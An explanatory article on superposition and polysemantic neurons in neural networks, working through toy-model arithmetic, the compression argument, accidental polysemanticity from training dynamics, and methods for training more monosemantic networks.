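# Whether superposition in neural networks can be removed or is a source of their capability

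## What superposition is and what the dispute is about

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, features have to share neurons, which makes the network's internal workings hard to interpret. Researchers have deliberately produced superposition in very small networks, and many suspect that it is widespread in large ones. They disagree about how much of it a capable network needs.

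### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, one per neuron, computed from the layer before. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the network's parameters, most of which are the weights in these sums. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer, taken in order, form an activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore maps every input to a point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. The number of dimensions is the layer's width.

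The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. Researchers call a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic, and some networks have many of them, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a well-known case from 2017, in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a vision network that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rarer in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues reported that few neurons were monosemantic in the language models they had studied.

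A feature does not have to sit on a single neuron, however. In the account that Elhage and colleagues set out, and that most later work adopts, each feature has a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and a strength, which says how strongly the feature is present on a given input. With strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum

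h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in a vector space. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, and only their representation as directions is linear.

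### Interference and feature sparsity

An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a layer with n dimensions represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of others, an error called interference.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a two-dimensional layer that stores three features, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The natural readout, the map that recovers feature values from the activations, projects the activation vector onto each of the three directions. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with strength 2. The projections are 2, −1 and −1, but the true values are 2, 0 and 0, so the two readings of −1 are interference. A ReLU applied to the readings sets both to zero, and the recovery is exact.

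If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 2, the readings become 1, 1 and −2, and after the ReLU each active feature appears at half its true strength. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. The vector is also zero when no feature is active, so no readout can tell those two inputs apart.

So the scheme works to the extent that features seldom occur together. Feature sparsity, meaning that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs, makes this more likely. If each of the three features appeared independently on 1 input in 100, two or more would coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000; if each appeared on half of all inputs, they would coincide half the time. Many of the features that a language model represents are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that such models have information about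 people with only modest public profiles, including the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads).

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. A wide layer can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, with only slight overlap between any two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one where far fewer features are active on any one input than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features in total.

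### A definition that leaves neurons out

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two conditions. Each feature in the set must have a direction that overlaps with at least one other feature's direction, meaning that their inner product is not zero. A single readout must also recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. They measure recovery by R², the share of the variation in a feature's strength that the readout captures. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the average. The recovery condition is needed because overlap alone is easy to arrange. A thousand directions can fit in two dimensions, but this counts as superposition only if the readout can still recover the features' values.

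These two conditions can also hold for a few features in a layer that has dimensions to spare, so Shi and colleagues separately count how many recoverable features a layer holds per dimension. "Superposition" usually means a count above one, which forces features to overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), for example, describes how a layer of dimension n may "linearly represent many more than n features".

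This definition does not mention neurons, and an example with a rotation shows why it should not. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feature strengths of 3 and 1 then produce activations of 3 and 1. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same strengths produce activations of about 1.41 and 2.83. Each neuron's value now depends on both features, so both neurons would look polysemantic if studied one at a time. But the two directions are still at right angles, and projecting the activation vector onto them recovers the strengths of 3 and 1 exactly. The layer has two features in two dimensions and they do not overlap, so they are not in superposition.

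The rotation is harmless as long as no nonlinear function acts on the neurons. With a ReLU on each neuron, feature 2 alone at strength 1 would give activations of −0.71 and 0.71. The ReLU would set the negative one to zero, and projection would then give both features at half strength. A function that acts on each neuron separately makes the neuron axes special, which favors aligning features with them during training. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings have none, so their individual coordinates have no inherent meaning.

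### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons observed in neural networks. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, because there are three well-understood ways a neuron can look polysemantic without it.

1. The features are at right angles but off the neuron axes, as in the rotation above. A privileged basis discourages this without ruling it out, and for sparse features the pressure to line up is weak, because the errors arise mainly on the rare inputs where two features coincide. Some computations also favour mixed neurons. A small ReLU network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can do so by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting one from the other. Its neurons then respond to x and to y, although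 the whole problem has only two dimensions.

2. The features are not directions. A network might encode something in the length of the activation vector, or in a curve through activation space. Shi and colleagues cite work that found days of the week and months laid out in circles inside language models, though some researchers think that overlapping one-dimensional features could produce the same circles. A method that looks for one direction per feature can misread such a code as a mixture.

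3. The network has no features in any useful sense. Theorists have built networks that work like a lookup table, packing information into the binary digits of their weights and extracting it digit by digit. Many of these constructions need weights so large, small or precise that ordinary training would be unlikely to find them. Something milder could still occur in a network that has to memorise a great deal of patternless data.

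*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that accidents of training can also put two features on one neuron, even when the layer has a neuron for each.

The labelling of neurons is unreliable. Researchers usually decide what a neuron means by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and Shi and colleagues cite a study in which random directions yielded coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as trained neurons did. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another problem. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than compressing two concepts. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the mixing in a real trained model comes from each cause. This matters to the dispute because the case for removing superposition with little loss of capability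 is stronger if much of the mixing was never compression.

### Why researchers would like to be rid of it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. Bereska and Gavves observe that if every neuron stood for one feature, understanding a network would be no harder than describing its neurons and the connections between them.

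Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, want such a list for safety. A complete list would let an auditor make claims about everything in a model, including that certain mechanisms are absent, whereas today an auditor can mostly report only what a search found. The researchers do not expect a capable model to lack a feature for deception, because a model of the world has to represent deceit, but it would be useful to show that no such feature takes part in particular computations.

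Superposition makes a model's features harder to list. If feature directions did not overlap, a researcher could find one, subtract it from the activations and move on to the next without affecting the rest. When they overlap, subtracting one also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it. The usual response is to leave the model as it is and estimate its feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, a much wider network trained to reconstruct the model's activations with only a few of its units active at a time. This does not affect the model's performance, but good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses the estimated directions. Building a model without superposition would avoid the estimation, but the model might perform worse.

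### Three claims that often travel together

"Superposition can be removed" may mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Two recent works show how easily these meanings are confused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition as a consequence of "architectural permissiveness" rather than an inevitable property of deep networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a workable way to fit many sparse features into few dimensions, because a network only needs to keep errors small enough not to harm its objective. Both could be right, though they sound opposed, because the first is about whether an architecture could exclude superposition and the second is about what a layer of a given size gains from it.

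- **Removal at any price.** There is some way to train a network that has no superposition, whatever that does to its performance or its running cost. Elhage and colleagues hold that there is, having removed superposition from their toy models with a simple training penalty, at the cost of a higher loss (the error that training minimises).

- **Cheap removal at a fixed number of neurons.** A network without superposition could match an ordinary one of the same width. Elhage and colleagues lean strongly against this: they expect a network with superposition to perform like a considerably larger one without it. Lecomte and colleagues offer a partial counterweight, since mixing that arises by accident is not obviously buying anything. They present their account as compatible with the older one, and they call for measurements of how much performance depends on mixing.

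- **Cheap removal at a fixed amount of arithmetic.** A network without superposition could match an ordinary one that performs the same number of calculations per input, however many neurons it has. Neurons and arithmetic rise together in standard designs, which compute every neuron on every input, but a design that skipped inactive neurons could have many more of them for the same work. Elhage and colleagues think it plausible that competitive models without superposition could come from this direction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, come closest to a price for current methods. Working at OpenAI, they trained language models with most weights set to zero and obtained much more readable mechanisms, for 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models of similar ability. Some mixing survived even so, and they leave open whether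 wider models would get rid of it or whether a little superposition is "fundamentally advantageous".

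## The compression argument: when sharing dimensions lowers the loss

The view that superposition is compression rests on four premises.

1. The data contain more useful features than the layer has dimensions.
2. The features are sparse.
3. A nonlinear readout can remove most of the interference.
4. The width of the layer is fixed.

According to this argument, if all four hold, a layer reaches a lower loss by letting features share dimensions than by keeping as many as fit at right angles and dropping the rest. Sharing would add error from interference, but less than the error from leaving features out. Whether that is true depends on the numbers, which can be worked out by hand in the smallest possible case.

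### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues compare two ways of using a one-dimensional layer to represent two features. Each feature is active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise, independently of the other. Only one feature can have the dimension to itself.

A dedicated code reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and ignores feature 2. If the readout always outputs 0 for feature 2, it is wrong whenever feature 2 is active, so the expected squared error is p.

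An antipodal code points the two features in opposite directions, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. If only feature 1 is active, h is 1 and the readings are correctly 1 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, h is −1 and the readings are correctly 0 and 1. If both are active, they cancel and both readings are 0, which gives a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p², which is less than p whenever p is below 1/2.

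This comparison is a little unfair to the dedicated code because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a readout with no information about feature 2 does better to output the feature's average, p, than 0. The dedicated code's error then falls to p(1 − p), and the antipodal code has lower error only when p is below 1/3. But the antipodal code's readout can be improved too. When h is 0, the chance that both features are active is q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), and outputting q for each lowers the error to 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For p up to 1/2, a ReLU readout can do this by adding a bias of q before the ReLU and scaling the weights down so that a feature active alone still reads 1. With the best readout for each code, the threshold returns to 1/2, where the two codes tie.

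| p | Dedicated, reports 0 | Dedicated, reports average | Antipodal, plain ReLU | Antipodal, best bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.152 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.320 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

For rare features the choice of baseline hardly matters: at p = 0.01 sharing cuts the error about fiftyfold either way.

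Without the ReLU, sharing a dimension gains nothing in this example. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of the antipodal code leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Summed over the two features, the error is p(1 − p), the same as the dedicated code's error when it outputs the average for the feature it doesn't store.

### The ReLU autoencoder

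Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such codes. In their synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say an exponential or power law would also be natural.

The network squeezes the list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, the same matrix does the reading, and b is a bias for each feature. Training minimises

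L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands in for how much feature i would help with a real task.

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

- When the features were always active, the two most important ones got a dimension each and the model dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two antipodal pairs and the model dropped the fifth.
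- At 90% sparsity, all five were present, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU alone does not remove this reading because it is positive. The trained models therefore learned a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small positive readings, and slightly longer directions, which restore the strength that the bias takes away.

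A model with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. Each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. On dense data, the model represented only the five most important features, at right angles to each other. As sparsity rose, it represented more features. The less important ones began sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important kept their own. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions. Without the ReLU, the same model represented only the top five at every sparsity level. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results.

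Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into the benefit of representing a feature and the interference between features that overlap. In the linear model, interference always cancels the gain from representing an extra feature. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active, and a negative bias keeps small positive interference from adding loss too. The sparser the data, the larger the share of nonempty inputs that have just one active feature.

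### Dedicated, shared or dropped

The model can therefore give a feature its own dimension, make it share one, or drop it. To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They varied the sparsity of the features and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first.

The binary example gives a simple version of their map. Suppose errors on feature 2 count v times as much as errors on feature 1, and use the plain readouts. The loss is vp if the model drops feature 2, p if it drops feature 1, and (1 + v)p² if the features share the dimension. Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss when v is between p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p. Below that range it is best to drop feature 2, and above it, to drop feature 1. The range runs from 1/9 to 9 at p = 0.1 and from 1/99 to 99 at p = 0.01, and it disappears at p = 1/2.

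At each boundary, the two neighbouring solutions have equal loss, but the best weights jump from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and it is why they thought superposition might be wholly avoidable. If superposition is a phase with a sharp boundary, there is a region without it, and a method that pushed a model into that region would remove superposition completely rather than just reduce it.

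This is a good argument that superposition can be removed, but it does not show that removal would raise the loss only slightly. The boundary depends on how rare and how important the features are, which are properties of the data and the task. Moving a network across it therefore means changing the training objective or the architecture, which usually makes the original loss worse. In the example at p = 0.01, forcing a dedicated code raises the error from 0.0002 to about 0.01.

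The boundaries on this map are not always sharp. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly for a model without biases. He found that in part of the map the best weights change gradually from one solution towards another. He also found a "confused feature" regime, in which both features are important and frequently active but point the same way, so the readout cannot tell them apart. The group at Redwood Research found that the map looks quite different with other activation functions, which gives some reason to hope that changing the architecture could move the boundary.

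### How much of a dimension each feature gets

The Redwood group, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the layer's dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i, with direction wᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, each of three directions in a triangle has 2/3, and each of five in a pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions. The pair uses up one dimension, and the triangle and the pentagon use up two each.

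Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity, which they called "dimensionality", and the features in their trained models clustered at these fractions. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average dimensionality stayed at one half across a wide range of sparsity.

In the best allocation of capacity, features that share dimensions all have the same marginal value, meaning that a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for each. Very important features get a full dimension, and very unimportant ones get none. Sharing makes sense only if returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension lowers the loss more than the second half. If returns increase instead, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or none, and superposition does not occur.

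Whether sharing dimensions lowers the loss depends on the data. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model that estimates a weighted sum of squared features using too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The features are independent and average zero. The answer depends on their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average second power, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The model should share dimensions only when the kurtosis is above 3, and then only among features of middling importance.

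Sparsity raises the kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 100, and features whose importance differs by a factor of almost fifty can share a dimension. The exact threshold holds only for this model, but more generally, sharing depends on the whole distribution of a feature's strength, not just on how often the feature is zero.

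Capacity describes geometry. As Shi and colleagues note, it does not measure how accurately a readout recovers a feature or whether the network uses it. For that, one has to know how large the overlaps are and how often they cause trouble. There is a floor on the overlaps. If d directions of length 1 sit in m dimensions, with d larger than m, then

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The proof is short. The table of inner products between the directions has d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. Their squares add up to the least when all m are equal, which gives d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the bound. The pentagon meets it exactly, at 7.5.

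For a more realistic example, suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features. The squared overlaps must total at least 90,000, or 9 per feature. If they are spread evenly, a typical overlap is 0.03. If each feature is active independently on 1 input in 1,000, about ten are active at once. The interference on any one reading then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, against a true signal of 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 removes practically all of it. If the overlaps stay the same but each feature is active on 1 input in 100, the standard deviation rises to 0.3. The same cut-off then lets through false readings on about 5% of the inactive features, or several hundred, compared with about a hundred features that are active.

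*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves limits of this kind for the same form of readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when the features are binary and the task is to identify the active ones. If the active features are random and the directions are well spread, recovery can succeed with up to the order of m/log d active features. If it has to work for every possible combination, the guarantee drops to the order of √m, even for directions that all overlap equally. For 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, these limits are roughly 110 and 30 active features, ignoring constant factors. How sparse the features must be therefore depends on the width, and rare bad combinations break the readout with far fewer active features than typical ones do.

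### Features that occur together

The argument so far has assumed that features are independent, but real ones are not. In the two-feature example, the antipodal code fails only when both features are active. Its error is 2pr, where r is the chance that one is active given that the other is. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without error, even if each is common.

Features that always occur together can also share a dimension without error by pointing in the same direction. If the readout assigns half the activation to each, the error is p(1 − r), which falls to zero when r is 1. This doesn't require a ReLU.

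The amount of overlap between two features is therefore a poor guide to how much it raises the loss. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure that also counts how often the two features are active together. It is zero for features that are never active together, whatever the angle between them. However, removing a false reading on an inactive feature still requires a nonlinearity.

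Elhage and colleagues saw both kinds of sharing in their toy models. Features that never occurred together had opposite directions. Features that occurred together were at right angles if there were enough dimensions and side by side if there were not. With even fewer dimensions, they merged into one direction.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks. They then trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder to compress these lists. The features are the words, so they are known exactly.

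Interference often improved the readings. "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas" because the two words tend to appear in the same passages. The twelve months formed a circle with no two at right angles, yet a purely linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "Beatles" was almost unreadable when presented alone, but its R² across real text was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved its reading in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

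Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear readout is enough to recover the features. In a model with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. Linear superposition was more prominent when the layer was narrow or training penalised large weights. The penalty favours linear superposition because separate directions of length 1 need a total squared weight close to the number of features, while the linear solution needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions.

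This complicates the first premise. Twelve months are twelve features, but if their occurrences vary together in only a few ways, a few dimensions can hold nearly all the information. Giving each month its own dimension would use up width and gain little accuracy. This kind of sharing is closer to principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, than to the scheme that depends on rare features and a ReLU. The 4,073 words that needed a nonlinear readout fit the original argument better. The experiment's task is only to rebuild a list of words, and a language model has to do much more.

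Prieto and colleagues also varied the width in a small test with twelve features correlated in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model reproduced the ring. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, every feature had its own dimension, so there was no superposition. In the text model, the months separated at a smaller width than the Roman numerals. The fixed-width premise therefore matters, and widening a layer may separate some groups of features at much smaller widths than others.

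### What the loss counts

The toy results also depend on a loss that penalises a false reading on an inactive feature as heavily as a missed reading on an active one. If the loss counted errors only on active features, a linear readout of the antipodal code in the two-feature example would be right whenever a single feature was active, because the reading of −1 on the other would not count. Its error would be 2p², the same as with the ReLU, so the argument would no longer need the nonlinearity premise.

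Such a loss makes the task too easy, though. Both features could point in the same direction without raising the loss, even though their activations in the layer would be indistinguishable. With binary features, a readout that always output 1 would have zero error.

A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts the next token, not how well it recovers features, so interference raises the loss only when it changes that prediction. A false reading that has no effect on later layers is harmless, but one that makes the wrong word more likely could raise the loss more than the toy loss suggests. The toy models cannot show how much a given error in feature recovery would raise a language model's loss.

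### From toy models to language models

Elhage and colleagues think that large language models are well within the range where sharing dimensions lowers the loss, mainly because useful features such as those for little-known people are rarely active. At p = 1/1,000,000, the error from dropping a feature in the two-feature example is 500,000 times the error from sharing. A feature then needs only about a millionth of its partner's importance for including it to lower the loss.

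Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, also limits how many features a layer can hold. If each feature is active with probability p, a layer can hold at most about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the limit is about 20 features per dimension if each is active on 1 input in 100, and about 70,000 if each is active on 1 in a million.

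Elhage and colleagues therefore expect a model with n neurons and superposition to perform like a monosemantic model with kn neurons. They do not estimate k, and the limit of 70,000 is a poor guide to it, because that limit describes how many features a layer could hold rather than how much they improve its predictions. A feature that appears once in a million tokens can only help on about one token in a million, so dropping it barely raises the loss. The value of k therefore depends on how many such features there are and how quickly their usefulness falls off. Elhage and colleagues say the importance and sparsity of features in real models still need to be estimated. They also leave open whether superposition would disappear if models were made large enough.

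The example of little-known people also has a weakness, because a network might represent an obscure researcher by combining more common features, such as a field, an employer and parts of a name, without a separate direction for that person. If so, the features could be far fewer and less rare than the facts the model can produce.

There are two more gaps between the toy result and the claim about kn neurons. The autoencoder only has to store and return features, but a layer in a language model also has to compute new ones, which may take more room. The claim is also about a fixed number of neurons, while Elhage and colleagues think the real constraint is the amount of arithmetic.

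## Mixed neurons that arise by accident of training

Lecomte and colleagues showed that a layer can end up with many mixed neurons even when it has a neuron for every useful feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity, as opposed to the necessary polysemanticity that lowers the loss when features outnumber neurons. The compression argument doesn't explain the incidental kind, because it attributes mixing to a shortage of neurons.

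### How two features settle on one neuron

Lecomte and colleagues explain the mechanism most fully in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. Their network is the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with a few changes. The number of hidden neurons, m, is at least as large as the number of features, n, there are no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss is

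L = Σᵢ [ (1 − Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where the inner sum runs over the other features. The first term pushes each feature's direction Wᵢ towards length 1, which a correct reading requires. The second penalises pairs of directions that overlap positively. The third is an L1 penalty, which charges λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

The L1 penalty gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, which it would otherwise lack because it has no nonlinear function of its own. For a direction of a given length, the penalty is smallest when the direction lies along one neuron. A direction of length 1 has a penalty of λ if it lies along a single neuron and 2λ if it is spread evenly over four neurons, with a weight of 0.5 on each.

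Training starts from small random weights, typically about 1/√m in size for a layer of m neurons. Up to constant factors, each weight of feature i then grows at a rate of (1 − Wᵢ · Wᵢ) times its own size, where Wᵢ is the vector of the feature's weights, and shrinks at a constant rate λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − Wᵢ · Wᵢ) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one remains. That is usually the weight that was largest at the start. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the weights start at around 0.01 and the largest at around 0.04, and which neuron has the largest weight is random.

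Sometimes two features have their largest weight on the same neuron. What happens next depends on the signs:

- If the two weights have the same sign, the directions overlap positively and the interference term shrinks both weights. One or both soon drop to zero, which frees the neuron from at least one of the features. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision.
- If the signs are opposite, the result is the antipodal code from the two-feature example, with one feature stored as positive values and the other as negative values. Nothing pushes the features apart, and Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

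A benign collision doesn't help a layer that had room for both features, but it does no harm either, because the two features never appear together in the training data.

### Counting the collisions

With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(2m) pairs share a neuron in this way. Half of these pairs have opposite signs, and they produce about n²/(4m) mixed neurons by the end of training.

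Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 mixed neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The researchers report that the trained networks followed the n²/m trend and that the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

For 1,000 features the same formulas give the following.

| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Mixed neurons | Features on a mixed neuron |
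|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

The top row is rough, because three or more features sometimes meet on one neuron when the layer is this crowded.

It therefore takes about 500,000 neurons to bring the expected number of colliding pairs down to one, and at that size the chance of no collision is still only about 37%. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, although the year has 365 days.

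Widening a network removes necessary mixing much faster than incidental mixing. Necessary mixing should disappear once there is a neuron for every useful feature, which takes n neurons for n features. Removing the last incidental collision takes on the order of n² neurons, or about 500 billion for a million features. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that widening is an unrealistic way to remove incidental polysemanticity.

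That conclusion assumes the goal is to eliminate mixed neurons entirely. Ten neurons per feature cut the share of affected features to about 5%, which might be acceptable to someone who wants most of a network to be readable but might not be to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism.

The n² scale also appears in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which proves that a training method for sparse autoencoders can recover the features of its data. The proof assumes at least n² neurons so that each feature has a neuron that favours it over all the others at initialisation. This condition is sufficient for the proof, so it doesn't show that training fails with fewer neurons.

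Since the collisions come from chance and training dynamics, Lecomte and colleagues expect that adjusting the training would work better than adding width. They suggest copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the layer's output stays the same, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then come to represent a different single feature. They report no test of this idea.

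### How far the mechanism reaches

One reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. The reader expected mixing to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if the features were independent and sometimes occurred together. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, and that the prediction was worth testing.

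Separate neurons are better for features that sometimes occur together, but once two such features have formed an antipodal pair, the L1 penalty opposes separating them gradually. Turning one direction away by a small angle ε reduces the error on inputs that contain both features by an amount proportional to ε², but raises the penalty by an amount proportional to ε. For a small enough turn, the increase in penalty is larger than the reduction in error, so the pair can survive some co-occurrence.

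A bigger limitation for language models is that the shared neuron has to take negative values. Researchers usually look for polysemantic neurons in layers where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron. If that function is a ReLU, the neuron cannot store a second feature as a negative value. Lecomte and colleagues point out that sharing can be harmless for other reasons. For example, two features that never occur in the same context could share a neuron with the same sign if later layers used the context to tell them apart. The n²/4m count does not estimate how often training produces that kind of sharing by accident.

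They also acknowledge that few modern networks use an L1 penalty on activations, but their later paper shows that noise in the neurons can lead to incidental polysemanticity even without that penalty.

### Steering training towards separate neurons

An earlier experiment is closer to a layer in a real network, because its neurons have a ReLU and its features occur together. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used 512 features, each active on 1 in 64 inputs, so an average input had eight active features. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the original 512 values from them.

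To classify a neuron, they activated each feature alone at full strength and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the ratio was above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but their internals were very different. Low rates produced many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. If each feature had settled on a neuron at random, about 128 pairs of features would have shared a neuron. Sharing is therefore not inevitable, at least in a network where a neuron cannot represent a second feature with negative values.

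Jermyn and colleagues then looked for a way to choose the outcome. The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, which stop a neuron from firing on weak interference, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. They therefore started every bias at about −1. At that value no neuron fires and training stalls, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and switched the decay off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with slightly lower loss than the networks that started with biases around zero. An L1 penalty on the activations, the more standard technique, did about as well at its best setting. (Activation penalties in language models raise further questions of cost.)

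The effect on the loss depended on the width:

- With 16 to 128 neurons, the negative bias made no detectable difference to the loss.
- With 256, 384 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse.
- With more than 512 neurons, they did slightly better.

When a network has enough neurons, giving each feature its own neuron seems to be the better solution for this task, but an ordinary training run can miss it. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons. They also doubt that any path of equal loss connects the mixed and unmixed networks, because if one did, they would expect the degree of mixing to keep changing after the loss had levelled off. The lack of such a path would explain why a network that starts out mixed tends to stay that way.

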